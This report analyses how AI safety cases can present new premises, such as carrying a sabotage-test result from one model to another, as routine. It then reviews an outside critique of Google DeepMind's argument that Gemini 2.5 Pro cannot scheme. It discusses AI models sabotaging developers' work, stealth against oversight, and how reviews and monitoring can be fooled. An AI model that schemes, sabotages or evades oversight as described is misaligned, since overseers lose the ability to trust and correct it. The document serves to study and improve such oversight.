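# New assumptions presented as routine steps in AI safety arguments

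## What a safety argument is and how an assumption can go unnoticed in it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms in Britain have written safety cases for decades, and AI developers have recently begun to adapt them to their most capable models. Like any argument, a safety case can depend on a premise that its readers never examine. This happens most easily when the premise is new but the text presents it as a routine use of a test, standard or precedent that everyone already accepts.

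The practice of writing safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, describe it as part of a change in regulation, in which the regulator set a goal and the operator, who knew the plant best, chose how to reach it and argued that the chosen means were good enough. Offshore oil and the railways adopted the practice after major accidents in the late 1980s. According to Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, the reader of a safety case should presume the system unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. They concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, use the term "paper safety" for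 the result of a failed safety case, a document that rubber-stamps a conclusion.

### The parts of the argument

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a small drone and the *claim* that it can fly safely in the current wind. Suppose the *evidence* is a reading from a wind gauge at the launch site, well under the drone's limit. The argument also needs a *warrant*, the reason why the evidence supports the claim. Here, the warrant is that wind at the launch site is a fair guide to the wind the drone will meet. (*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls the warrant an "argument", which can be confusing because most people use that word for the whole document.) The warrant depends on an *assumption*, a condition that the author takes as true without proving it. In this case, the assumption is that the wind higher up is not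 much stronger.

A *defeater* is a specific doubt which, if true, would undermine a claim or the step leading to it. For the drone, Gohar and colleagues suggest unexpected wind shear or turbulence at higher altitudes. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they undermine. News that the same drone crashed in this wind last week would count directly against the claim, and a broken gauge would make the evidence unreliable. With wind shear, the gauge works and the reading is correct, but the inference from the reading to the claim fails. A missing assumption also undermines the inference, so a reviewer who checks a document fact by fact can find every sentence true and miss the fault.

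Every safety case relies on assumptions, and they are not faults in themselves. In a safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues, the author allows for a year of improvement in the prompts and software around the model, adds a margin for further training, and commits to writing a new case once the model exceeds those allowances. A reader who thinks a year is too generous can dispute the figure because it is stated. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, even allow premises that a safety case's author knows to be false, such as simplified models, provided the author shows that they are true enough for the decision.

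### The documents AI developers publish

Much of what AI developers publish about safety comes in forms other than a full safety case. A *safety framework* is a developer's published set of rules for which risks it tests for, what thresholds it sets, and what it does when a model crosses one. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) counted twelve companies that published frameworks in 2025 and found that implementation can be mixed. A *system card* is published with a model and describes the model's tests and safeguards. Companies often use the older name "model card" (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). A *risk report* is a periodic document in which a developer argues how large the risks from its models are. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a safety framework called the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that requires a risk report every three to six months,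 covering all its publicly deployed models.

A framework applies to all of a company's leading models, whereas a safety case concerns one system. Buhl and colleagues conclude that a safety case must show that the developer followed its framework and also explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable. That explanation brings out premises the framework may leave unstated, such as the premise that a model below the capability thresholds is safe enough to release.

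*External review* is an assessment of a developer's argument by people outside the company. A *novelty trigger* is a rule that requires extra review when a product, method or policy is new or changed. Anthropic's policy contains one that applies when the company publicly deploys a model it determines to be significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public. The company must then publish an analysis of the new model without waiting for the next risk report.

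### Three tests and an invented example

An *undeclared new assumption* is a premise that meets three tests:

- the conclusion fails without it;
- the standard or precedent that the author cites does not cover it;
- the text does not flag it as new.

Imagine a company that wants to release model B. Its framework includes a sabotage test, which checks whether a model will secretly damage its developers' work. The company argues as follows:

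1. Our safety framework accepts the sabotage test as evidence that a model is safe to release.
2. Model A passed the sabotage test.
3. Model B is similar to model A.
4. The test result therefore applies to model B.
5. Model B is safe to release.

The sentence about similarity meets all three tests. First, the conclusion depends on it, because nobody has tested model B and the company has no other evidence about it. Second, the framework accepts a test result for the model that was tested, but it has no rule for applying that result to another model and doesn't define "similar". Third, the company states the similarity as flatly as it reports A's result, without giving a reason or indicating that it is making such a transfer for the first time.

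Sentences of this kind are *carry-over claims*, which assert that a finding about an earlier system also holds for a later one. "Similar" could mean that the two models share an architecture or get nearly the same scores on standard benchmarks, but the argument works only if B resembles A in whatever makes a model pass or fail the sabotage test. If B went through an extra round of training that rewarded it for finishing long tasks unsupervised, the company could be right about the architecture and the benchmarks but wrong to assume that B would do as well as A on the test.

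Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, work through a close cousin of this case in ordinary software. A team wants to show that its test oracle, the means by which it judges whether each test came out right, is sound. As evidence it offers extensive validation of the oracle against the previous version of the system. That seems fairly strong until a critic asks whether the requirements have changed since then, and the answer is "yes, a little". The evidence has no bearing on the requirements that changed. To express this they borrow a measure of evidential weight from Kemeny and Oppenheim:

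(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c))

Here e is the evidence and c is the claim. P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | ¬c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The measure is positive for strong evidence, near zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim.

For the invented company, e is model A's pass and c is the claim that model B is safe. Suppose the models are so alike that A's pass had a probability of 0.9 if B is safe and only 0.1 if B is not. The measure comes to 0.8 divided by 1.0, or 0.8, and A's pass is good evidence about B. Now suppose that the extra training broke the connection, so that A's pass had a probability of 0.9 either way. The measure is zero. The test, the pass and the framework are the same in both calculations, and the whole difference comes from what "similar" amounts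 to. (Bloomfield and Rushby do not in most cases recommend putting real numbers into the formula. They think rough judgements of low, medium and high do most of the good.)

The word can also affect whether B gets its own analysis. Under a novelty trigger like Anthropic's, a company does not have to analyse B separately if it judges that B is not significantly more capable than A. The judgement used to apply A's result to B may then also remove the requirement for the review that would have examined that judgement.

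Some actual rules are more explicit than the invented framework. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI recognises models that are "similarly safe or safer", and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that developers need not publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports for a model that qualifies. A wiki article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, adds that a developer who can demonstrate similarity may skip independent external evaluation, and that the comparison is based on benchmark performance and characteristics such as architecture. A developer who relies on this provision at least has criteria to meet, although it remains open whether architecture and benchmark scores predict how a model behaves in a sabotage test. Anthropic's policy states that the company expects to analyse similar models together in its risk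 reports, "with appropriate justification for any such groupings", but the clause does not specify what would make a justification appropriate.

The debate over whether AI developers should write safety cases contains a real argument of the same shape. Feakins and colleagues reconstruct it from two founding papers, one of them by Buhl and colleagues. The argument is roughly that safety-critical industries have used safety cases, that the techniques of those industries translate to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), and that developers of frontier AI should therefore use safety cases. The middle step is a carry-over claim. Feakins and colleagues object that the AI literature adopted the name but much less of the technique, in particular the habit of managing hazards from the first design decisions through to decommissioning. To the extent that they are right, the industrial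 precedent gives little support to safety cases for AI. It is more doubtful that the premise was undeclared, because Buhl and colleagues flagged it fairly thoroughly. They wrote that there was still little clarity about what a safety case for frontier AI would look like, and advised decision-makers not to rely on such cases until the methods were more robust.

### Three authors, one sentence

Authors with quite different knowledge and intentions could write "Model B is similar to model A". One might know that nobody has shown the models to be alike in the ways that matter, and deliberately conceal this by choosing the word "similar" so that reviewers will pass over it.

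Another believes the sentence but wants the release to go ahead, and has looked harder for resemblances than for differences. This is motivated reasoning, which doesn't require dishonesty. Bloomfield and Rushby call confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information as confirming what one already believes, a natural concern when the purpose of the work is to build a case in support of a system. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) identifies conflicted incentives as another hazard when developers write their own cases.

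A third author extends the framework honestly, with good reason to think B falls within its purpose, and may have left the reasons out because they seemed too obvious to write down. Such extensions are ordinary and often necessary, because no framework covers every future model and somebody has to be the first to decide whether a rule written for one case applies to the next.

Anthropic (2026) describes an extension of its own in its log of policy changes. Its first policy named placeholder tasks for testing how well a model could work autonomously. The company later replaced them with other evaluations, although an ambiguity in the policy "could be interpreted as also requiring a policy update". It considered the new evaluations a stronger test of the same benchmark, tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and it then rewrote the policy to remove the ambiguity. The account fits honest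 extension, but it dates from October 2024, after the evaluations in question, and the company itself judged that the lapse posed minimal risk. In February 2026 Anthropic handled a weak premise differently, by declaring it. It had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but it stated that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it published a separate report on sabotage risk so as not to rely on them alone. Readers may still doubt the conclusion about the threshold.

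Using AI to draft safety cases makes this sorting harder. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that AI-generated material can look coherent without any human understanding behind it. A safety case produced that way could contain the word "similar" even though no one at the company had decided whether the models were similar.

Readers can't tell from the sentence alone whether its author hid the assumption or failed to notice it. Proof of concealment requires evidence that the author knew about the assumption. This could be an early draft with a caveat that the final version lacks, together with a message explaining why it was removed, or a test of model B whose bad result was left out of the document. A missing caveat without the message proves little, since an editor may have cut it for length.

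Motivated reasoning shows up as unequal treatment of good and bad results. A company that accepts that model B passes the sabotage test because model A passed might not have accepted that B fails if A had failed. If it carries good results over to new models but orders new tests after bad ones, it is using two standards of similarity, quite possibly without noticing. It would also help to know whether anyone was assigned to look for differences between the models, and whether management had set the launch date before the comparison began.

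Honest extension is most believable when the author wrote down the reasons for treating the models alike before knowing what those reasons would allow, and has kept to them when they were inconvenient. Nearly all of this evidence is in the company's internal drafts, messages and test logs. A reviewer who can't see them can still ask what "similar" means and request a test of model B without knowing which author wrote the sentence.

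## Why authors gain from calling a new premise routine: the theory

Declaring a new premise invites questions about it. Reviewers may ask for more tests, the release may slip, and the premise may not survive. If the author presents the same premise as routine, none of this happens unless somebody notices. An author who knows about the premise and cares only about cost will therefore leave it undeclared when

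C > p × L

C is the burden of review that the company avoids by staying silent about the premise, including the risk that reviewers would reject it. p is the probability that someone detects the premise anyway. L is the company's total loss if that happens, including the review it must then undergo.

The invented company wants to release model B because model A passed the sabotage test. Suppose that stating the similarity premise openly would cost the company $10 million in delay, and that being caught leaving it unstated would cost $60 million. If the company puts the chance of being caught at 0.1, leaving the premise unstated saves $10 million at an expected cost of $6 million. Stating it is cheaper only if the chance of being caught exceeds C/L, which here is one in six.

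Review can alter any of the three terms. Starting each time from the same figures:

| Kind of review | What changes | C against p × L, in $ million | Cheaper course |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers read internal test logs as well as the published document | p rises from 0.1 to 0.3 | 10 against 18 | Declare |
| Reviewers fully examine a random quarter of the documents that claim to be routine | p rises to 0.325 | 10 against 19.5 | Declare |
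| Reviewers offer a fast track for declared premises | C falls from 10 to 4 | 4 against 6 | Declare |
| A regulator can fine the company $90 million | L rises from 60 to 150 | 10 against 15 | Declare |
| A novelty trigger adds review for anything declared new, with no check on the rest | C rises from 10 to 20 | 20 against 6 | Stay silent |

(The second row assumes that a full examination always finds the premise. The fine in the fourth is far larger than California's AI safety law, SB 53, allows. That law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and one such penalty would raise p × L only from 6 to 6.1, so silence would stay cheaper.)

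The novelty trigger is meant to expose new premises, but it also gives authors a reason not to admit them. It works only if an author can't avoid it by calling a new premise "similar" to an old one, so somebody has to check the documents that claim to contain nothing new.

The inequality can hold even when the premise is good. A company with excellent reasons for treating the models alike has a small L, because it can give those reasons if the premise is discovered, so it will stay quiet even if C is modest. A company with poor reasons has a larger L but also a larger C, because its premise would probably fail review. Both may say nothing, and their documents then look the same to the reader.

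### Why silence should give the author away

A result in economics suggests that authors should not benefit from this silence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says there are at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said seven. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that is consistent with his words, he does best to tell them the exact number.

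Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* uses the example of student grades spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students with at least 3.8 reveal their grades, the average among the silent is 2.9, so anyone with a grade between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by revealing it. When they do, the silent average falls to 2.45, and students with grades between 2.45 and 2.9 gain by revealing theirs. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues down to the bottom of the class.

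Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party chooses what data a decision-maker sees. His examples include a regulated firm facing its regulator, a position close to that of an AI developer with a safety case.

Applied to assumptions, the argument would predict that companies disclose their premises even if no rule requires it. Reviewers would know that transferring a result from model A to model B requires a premise about their similarity, and that the company has compared the two. If the document left out the comparison, they would infer that it went badly. Companies whose comparisons went well would therefore publish them, and companies with middling comparisons would follow to avoid being taken for the worst.

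This reasoning depends on several conditions. Grossman's seller makes statements that anyone can check afterwards for free, like the number of oranges in a box or the weight of a diamond. Grossman sets aside claims that no third party can easily verify, such as that a product will "make the buyer happy". "Model B is similar to model A" seems closer to this second kind of claim, at least until someone specifies in what respect the models are similar. Milgrom points out that his reader can detect any withholding, and can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which few reviewers of a safety case can do.

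Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of N pieces of information. The game then has an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the k most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that whatever he hasn't seen is no better than the worst item he has seen, so he isn't exactly fooled, but he doesn't learn what the missing items are. A reviewer with time to check twenty premises out of a hundred may likewise suspect the other eighty without knowing which ones to ask about.

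### Why it often does not

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news that would move their company's share price but wouldn't change its future earnings. One answer associated with his paper is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding news or has none, so they give all silent managers some benefit of the doubt.

In the apple trade, this would mean that some sellers have never looked inside the box. Those who have looked and found few apples can now keep quiet and pass for the others. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of lecture notes, gives the value y below which an informed seller stays silent as the solution of

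q(μ − y) = (1 − q) ∫ F(x) dx

where q is the probability that a seller doesn't know, μ is the average number of apples, F(x) is the share of boxes with x apples or fewer, and the integral runs from the lowest possible number up to y. If every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely and half the sellers have never looked, y comes to about 41. Buyers pay for 41 apples when they hear nothing, and a seller with five apples gets that price by saying nothing. If only one seller in ten has never looked, y falls to about 24. As q approaches zero, so does y, and Grossman's result returns.

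In a safety case, the author with no new premise to declare corresponds to the seller who never looked. But Dye's uninformed managers have average news, whereas a document with no new premise should be better than average because it relies only on accepted ones. This difference makes silence more attractive. Suppose half of all documents contain no new premise and deserve a confidence of 90 out of 100, while the rest contain one whose strength is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The threshold then rises to about 67, so only authors whose premise is stronger than that gain by declaring it.

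A cost of disclosure has a similar effect even when everyone knows that the author has something to disclose. Smith presents Verrecchia's (1983) model, in which the seller pays a fixed cost to disclose. If the apples are evenly spread as before and the cost is 10 apples, sellers with fewer than 20 stay silent. Doubling the cost doubles the threshold to 40. This cost corresponds to C in the inequality, so the model also helps explain why a novelty trigger can backfire.

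Smith thinks costs are the more likely explanation for silence when managers clearly have the information. That may also be the better explanation for an AI company's silence, since the company trained both models and must know a good deal about how they differ. But outsiders often can't tell whether the company ever asked if those differences matter for the sabotage test, and to that extent Dye's explanation applies too.

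What the reader knows about the author therefore matters a great deal. Dye found in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. A reviewer who knows that model B went through an extra round of training knows there was something to discuss, and can hold the company's silence against it. Jiang adds that bad news from elsewhere in an industry is more likely to prompt a firm to disclose its own. If one AI developer published a careful comparison of two of its models, its competitors would probably find it harder to say nothing about theirs.

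If authorities enforce a duty to disclose only some of the time, it closes only part of the gap. Franke and Simons (2023) added such a duty to Dye's model for firms below a set value. Low-value firms disclosed because the duty required it, high-value firms disclosed by choice, and those in the middle stayed silent. A rule that made developers declare their most doubtful premises might similarly leave undeclared the premises that are neither alarming nor well supported.

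All these models assume that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple game where senders chose what to disclose to receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. This worked to some extent, because many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, at least when they got no repeated feedback. Reviewers of AI safety cases get very little feedback. If an AI model passes review and causes no visible harm, they still can't tell whether the premise behind its release was sound or they were lucky.

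### How an author can do this without meaning to

The explanation so far requires an author who knows about the premise and weighs the odds, but motivated reasoning can produce the same document without that calculation. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argues that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a justification that would "persuade a dispassionate observer", and adopt the conclusion only if they succeed. They search their memory for beliefs and rules that support it, and sometimes combine these into new ones. Someone who hopes to do well at university, for instance, may recall past successes more readily than failures. People don't notice that the search is one-sided, or that with a different goal they might have justified the opposite conclusion.

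An accepted standard is almost ideal for someone looking for reasons to support a conclusion she already wants. An engineer who wants model B released and looks for support will soon remember that the framework accepts the sabotage test and that model A passed it. Both claims are true and would satisfy a dispassionate observer. But she would have to make a separate effort to ask whether the framework covers model B.

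Kunda also reviews evidence about what reduces bias. In experiments by Tetlock, people who expected to justify their views to others were less swayed by whatever they had read first when they judged guilt in a simulated murder trial. This worked only if they were told before they saw the evidence that they would have to justify their views. Time pressure made biases of this sort worse. If the same holds for safety cases, a developer who learns of an external review after finishing the draft will defend the draft rather than rethink it. Expecting to justify oneself can also do harm, and in another of the studies it made people more likely to let irrelevant details make their predictions less extreme. All these findings come from laboratory tasks, mostly judgements about strangers, which are very different from an engineer's comparison of two models.

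Prior belief is enough to cause confirmation bias, even in an author who has no wish for the conclusion to be true. An author who has worked with the company's models for years and has never seen one attempt sabotage may read every result about model B as further evidence that they don't. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), Nancy Leveson, probably the best-known critic of safety cases, objects that authors look for evidence to support a conclusion they have already reached. Critics often attribute this to a presumption that the system is safe enough, which is the opposite of what Buhl and colleagues ask the reader to presume. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins dismiss some objections to safety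 cases as resting on false premises but count the risk of confirmation bias among the credible ones.

Wishful reasoning and honest prior belief are hard to tell apart from outside. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) treats how to separate them as an open question after decades of research. The distinction may matter less to a reviewer than the fact that neither responds to penalties as the inequality predicts. An author who doesn't see the premise puts the chance of detection at zero, so the expected penalty is zero however large L is. A larger L can still have an indirect effect if it persuades the company to pay someone to look for premises its authors have missed.

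### Why the reviewer may go along with it

Reviewers have their own reasons to accept a routine label, one of which is that it saves them time. Suppose a reviewer has 40 hours for a document that contains 120 premises, an average of 20 minutes each. If the document presents 100 of them as routine and the reviewer spends five minutes on each of those, 95 minutes remain for each of the other 20. This is a sensible way to work, and it is why authors gain from the label. The wish to save effort can also bias a reviewer's judgement. Hutmacher and colleagues list it among the goals that may set off motivated reasoning, so a tired reviewer may sincerely find it more convincing that a premise is routine.

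Deference also discourages reviewers from challenging a premise that the author calls routine. The author knows the system better than the reviewer does, and a reviewer who questions whether the sabotage test covers model B may seem to be questioning the test itself, along with the colleagues who accepted it for model A. If the reviewer accepts the label and something goes wrong, everyone who relied on the standard shares the blame, but a reviewer whose objection turns out to be mistaken is blamed alone for the delay.

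An internal reviewer's bonus or standing may also depend on the same launch date as the author's, in which case the reviewer personally bears part of C. A regulator whose managers count completed reviews is under similar but weaker pressure. Each of these pressures lowers p, and an author who has worked with the same reviewers before will know roughly by how much.

### One weak step among twelve

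A long argument makes a weak premise easier to miss and hardly any less harmful. Consider a safety case with twelve steps, all of which must hold. Eleven have a probability of 0.99 and the twelfth, the claim that the models are similar, has a probability of 0.6. If the steps are independent, the probability that all of them hold is

0.99¹¹ × 0.6 ≈ 0.54

A reader who takes the twelfth step for another routine one gives it 0.99 as well and computes

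0.99¹² ≈ 0.89

This reader thinks there is an 11 per cent chance that something in the argument fails, when the chance is 46 per cent. Better evidence for the other eleven steps would barely help, since making them all certain would raise the chance that the whole argument holds only from 54 to 60 per cent. A spot check would probably miss the weak step. A reviewer who picks three of the twelve steps at random has a one in four chance of picking it. If the reviewer then recognises the weakness half the time, p is 0.125, which is still below the one in six at which the invented company would declare. Researchers who study debate between AI systems as a way of supervising them face a related problem, which they call obfuscated arguments.

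Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that learning whether one holds gives the reader no information about the others. Real steps are seldom independent, but that makes little difference in this example. The probability that all twelve hold can rise to 0.60, the probability of the weakest step, if the steps tend to fail together, and drops to 0.49 if they never do. The mistaken reader's figure can range from 0.88 to 0.99 in the same way, well above the correct range.

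Independence matters much more when a safety case offers a second line of argument in case the first one fails. If each line has a 0.9 probability of holding and the two are independent, at least one holds with a probability of 0.99. But suppose both depend on the same similarity premise, which has a probability of 0.6. If the premise is true, the probability that at least one line holds is still 0.99, but if it is false, both fail. The overall probability that at least one holds therefore drops to 0.6 × 0.99, or about 0.59. A reader who misses the premise will think the case has two independent safeguards, when a single false premise would defeat both.

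Even the correct figure of 0.54 is the probability that the argument holds, not that the system is safe. Model B might be safe although it has little in common with model A. Researchers at NASA knew of little evidence that any proposed technique for calculating confidence in safety arguments would give trustworthy results in practice. The example shows how much one mislabelled step can matter, but it would be a mistake to use the same calculation to certify anything.

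### What pulls authors towards candour

Companies that expect to face the same reviewers again have more to lose than a single release. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises a model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers keep quality high for the sake of future profits. Suppose detection would lead reviewers to impose the full $10 million review on each of the invented company's next ten releases. L would rise from $60 million to $160 million, and the expected cost of silence from $6 million to $16 million, which is enough to make the company declare the premise. Grossman deliberately left such relationships out of his model to make conditions as favourable as possible to non-disclosure.

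Managers do often disclose bad news. Smith cites an estimate by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that the standard models can't explain how often managers forecast it. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or may fear lawsuits if they reveal the news late. Anthropic said it had relied partly on subjective assessments to rule out a capability threshold for Claude Opus 4.6. That statement would fit a desire for such a reputation, but it would fit honesty equally well.

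Liability is less dependable than reputation because it can act on both sides of the inequality. The prospect of damages raises L, but a company that writes down that its safety case depends on an untested premise also creates evidence that a plaintiff could use against it, which raises the cost of declaring. The balance probably depends on whether courts treat a candid warning as a defence or an admission.

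Some authors instead have reason to exaggerate novelty. Patent offices grant patents only for new inventions, and scientific journals prefer new findings, so authors writing for either gain nothing by calling their work routine and may lose the patent or the publication. An AI company could describe the same training method as a breakthrough in a research paper and as a minor variation in a safety case, much as some makers of medical devices call the same device both new and equivalent to an old one. Where both descriptions exist, a reviewer can compare them without access to the company's internal files.

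This theory can't be used to estimate how often authors pass off new premises as routine. Nobody has measured C, p and L for AI developers, and a document without a declaration may contain no new premise. Counting the cases that reviewers catch isn't enough either, because the total depends on the share they catch. If they find five undeclared premises in a hundred documents, with at most one in each, the true number is about ten if they catch half of them, and a hundred if they catch one in twenty.

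## An outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument is part of *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, a paper by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues. In April 2026 six outside reviewers led by Stephen Barrett published their assessment of the argument as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Their main finding concerns the premise that ordinary workplace oversight stops people from causing severe harm.

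### How the argument works

Phuong and colleagues do not try to show that the model means well. They suppose that it doesn't, and argue that it lacks the ability to do serious damage, which safety researchers call an inability argument. The two abilities in question are *stealth*, the ability to get around oversight, and *situational awareness*, the ability to work out and use relevant facts about the setting in which the model is running. The argument has three steps:

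1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The third step follows from the first two, so any fault must be in the premises. Showing that the model lacks either stealth or situational awareness is enough to reach the conclusion.

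The stealth route starts from a claim about human employees. According to the paper's diagram, people under a company's default oversight cannot cause severe harm. In the text, the claim is only that oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. If AI systems are like people in the relevant respects and the company watches them at least as closely, then a misaligned AI would need to match those people's skill to do the same. Phuong and colleagues appeal to expert consensus for the claim that it would also need situational awareness.

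The evidence for the second step comes from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the model solved two tests from each set. On eight of the situational awareness tests, it never succeeded in 50 trials. The stealth results were less reassuring, since on two tests the model did about as well as people, with success rates of roughly 45 and 35 per cent.

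### What the reviewers did

The six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with them. Some of the reviewers had never worked on a safety case. They followed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases that one of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, had developed with Rushby.

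The reviewers began with background reading. Each then read the argument alone and wrote down doubts, so that the team would not settle too early on one view. Next they tried to establish what the safety case covered and which decision it supported, and they checked its form and logic claim by claim. The paper does not describe the system around the model, so they wrote their own description with eleven components, including the software that gives the model its tools and the people who can shut it down. They brainstormed ways the system could cause severe harm and worked out four of them in detail. They then split up to weigh the test results and look for evidence against the premises. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

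When the reviewers pooled their notes from the first reading, many of their later findings already appeared as doubts, and the more experienced reviewers had spotted more of them. With closer contact, they write, they could have quickly rejected the case and asked for the missing material before spending more time on it. A much shorter review might therefore catch many of the same problems, though nobody has tried one on this case.

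Timing may be a bigger obstacle to an outside review than the labour. Phuong and colleagues limited their claim to the model's immediate successors within four months, so a three-month review that began on the day of publication would have taken up most of that period. Google released an updated version of Gemini 2.5 Pro only six weeks after the March 2025 version.

### Can people under ordinary oversight cause severe harm?

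The diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence for the premise about employees. The reviewers looked for this evidence and found no formal threat modelling, worked examples, case studies or data, only a short paragraph on the history of employee oversight, which they call an "intuitive analogy". The label has some basis, because the paper describes three ways a scheming model could do harm: by sabotaging code, research or decisions. But those are threats from AI, and the premise is about what people can do. Nothing in the review suggests that anyone chose the label to mislead.

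Google DeepMind had disclosed weaknesses on either side of this premise. The reviewers list twenty defeaters and credit the company with publishing ten of them. Five of those ten concern whether AI systems resemble employees and whether companies will watch them as closely. For example, an AI may act faster than its overseers or produce more code than people can review. None of the ten concerns the employees themselves. The premise therefore comes close to being an undeclared new assumption. The support cited in the paper does not cover it, no caveat marks it as unproven, and the stealth route fails without it. The conclusion could still hold if the other route were strong enough.

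The reviewers also looked for cases in which people had caused severe harm despite ordinary oversight, and they rely mainly on two. In both, one bad change got past the ordinary checks without anyone needing stealth. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put UK losses alone at $2 billion or more, but the headline of the article they cite reads "up to £2.3bn", which is an upper limit. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

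Whether these cases count depends on the definition of severe harm, which Phuong and colleagues do not give. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's general account of its safety work, describes it as harm consequential enough "to significantly harm humanity". Shah, Irpan and colleagues deliberately leave the exact threshold open because they think society should set it. The reviewers needed a figure, so they chose losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight's loss is less than half of the $1 billion. CrowdStrike's outage meets the reviewers' threshold, but a reader who takes the word "humanity" seriously might say it falls far short of severe harm.

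Both cases were also accidents, whereas the argument is about deliberate harm. Taken literally, the premise in the diagram covers accidents too, so a large enough accident refutes it. But the stealth route needs only the narrower premise that an employee who sets out to cause severe harm will fail unless they are exceptionally good at hiding it.

Accidents count against the narrower premise as well, though less directly. CrowdStrike's checks let a harmful update through. Checks of that kind examine the update and not its author's motives, so they would presumably have passed the same update if somebody had written it on purpose. On the other hand, software companies release a great many updates and very few of them cause a disaster. A saboteur would have to know in advance which fault the checks would miss, and might attract attention while finding out. Employers also rely on background checks,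 colleagues' suspicions and the fear of prison, none of which prevents an honest mistake. (Some of these would probably not work on an AI, but that is a problem for the comparison between AI systems and people.)

So the accidents refute "cannot" but are compatible with "almost never". The reviewers claim only that the cases put pressure on the premise and weaken the inference from it. "Almost never" might be enough to support the paper's abstract, which calls the model "almost certainly incapable" of such harm. But "almost never" would need an estimate of how often oversight fails, and the reviewers found no data behind the premise.

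A better counterexample appears in a single sentence of the review's appendix. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after one of its traders had hidden unauthorised bets. He acted deliberately, under the ordinary oversight of a large bank, and the loss is well above the reviewers' threshold. But he presumably did not want the bank to lose the money, and it is debatable how skilfully he hid the bets. If he was exceptionally skilled, the case is consistent with the guarded version of the premise.

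### What the tests support

The safety case applies to "internal deployment", another term that Phuong and colleagues leave undefined. It could mean use within Google DeepMind or within all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Oversight that works for a few research teams might not work across all of Google. The reviewers also could not tell whether the claim covers the model alone or the model with the tools, memory and other software around it.

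That ambiguity affects the test results, because Google DeepMind mainly tested the model by itself. The reviewers weighed the results using the comparison behind Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure, but they published verbal grades instead of numbers because the estimates were too subjective and the tests overlapped. They judged that the stealth tests moderately support the claim that the model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on those particular tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in real use. They gave the situational awareness tests the same two grades.

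This is partly because there were fewer independent tests than the totals suggest. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests depend on whether the model notices that it has to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. Of the five stealth tests, they think two meaningfully support the claim and two are weak evidence against it.

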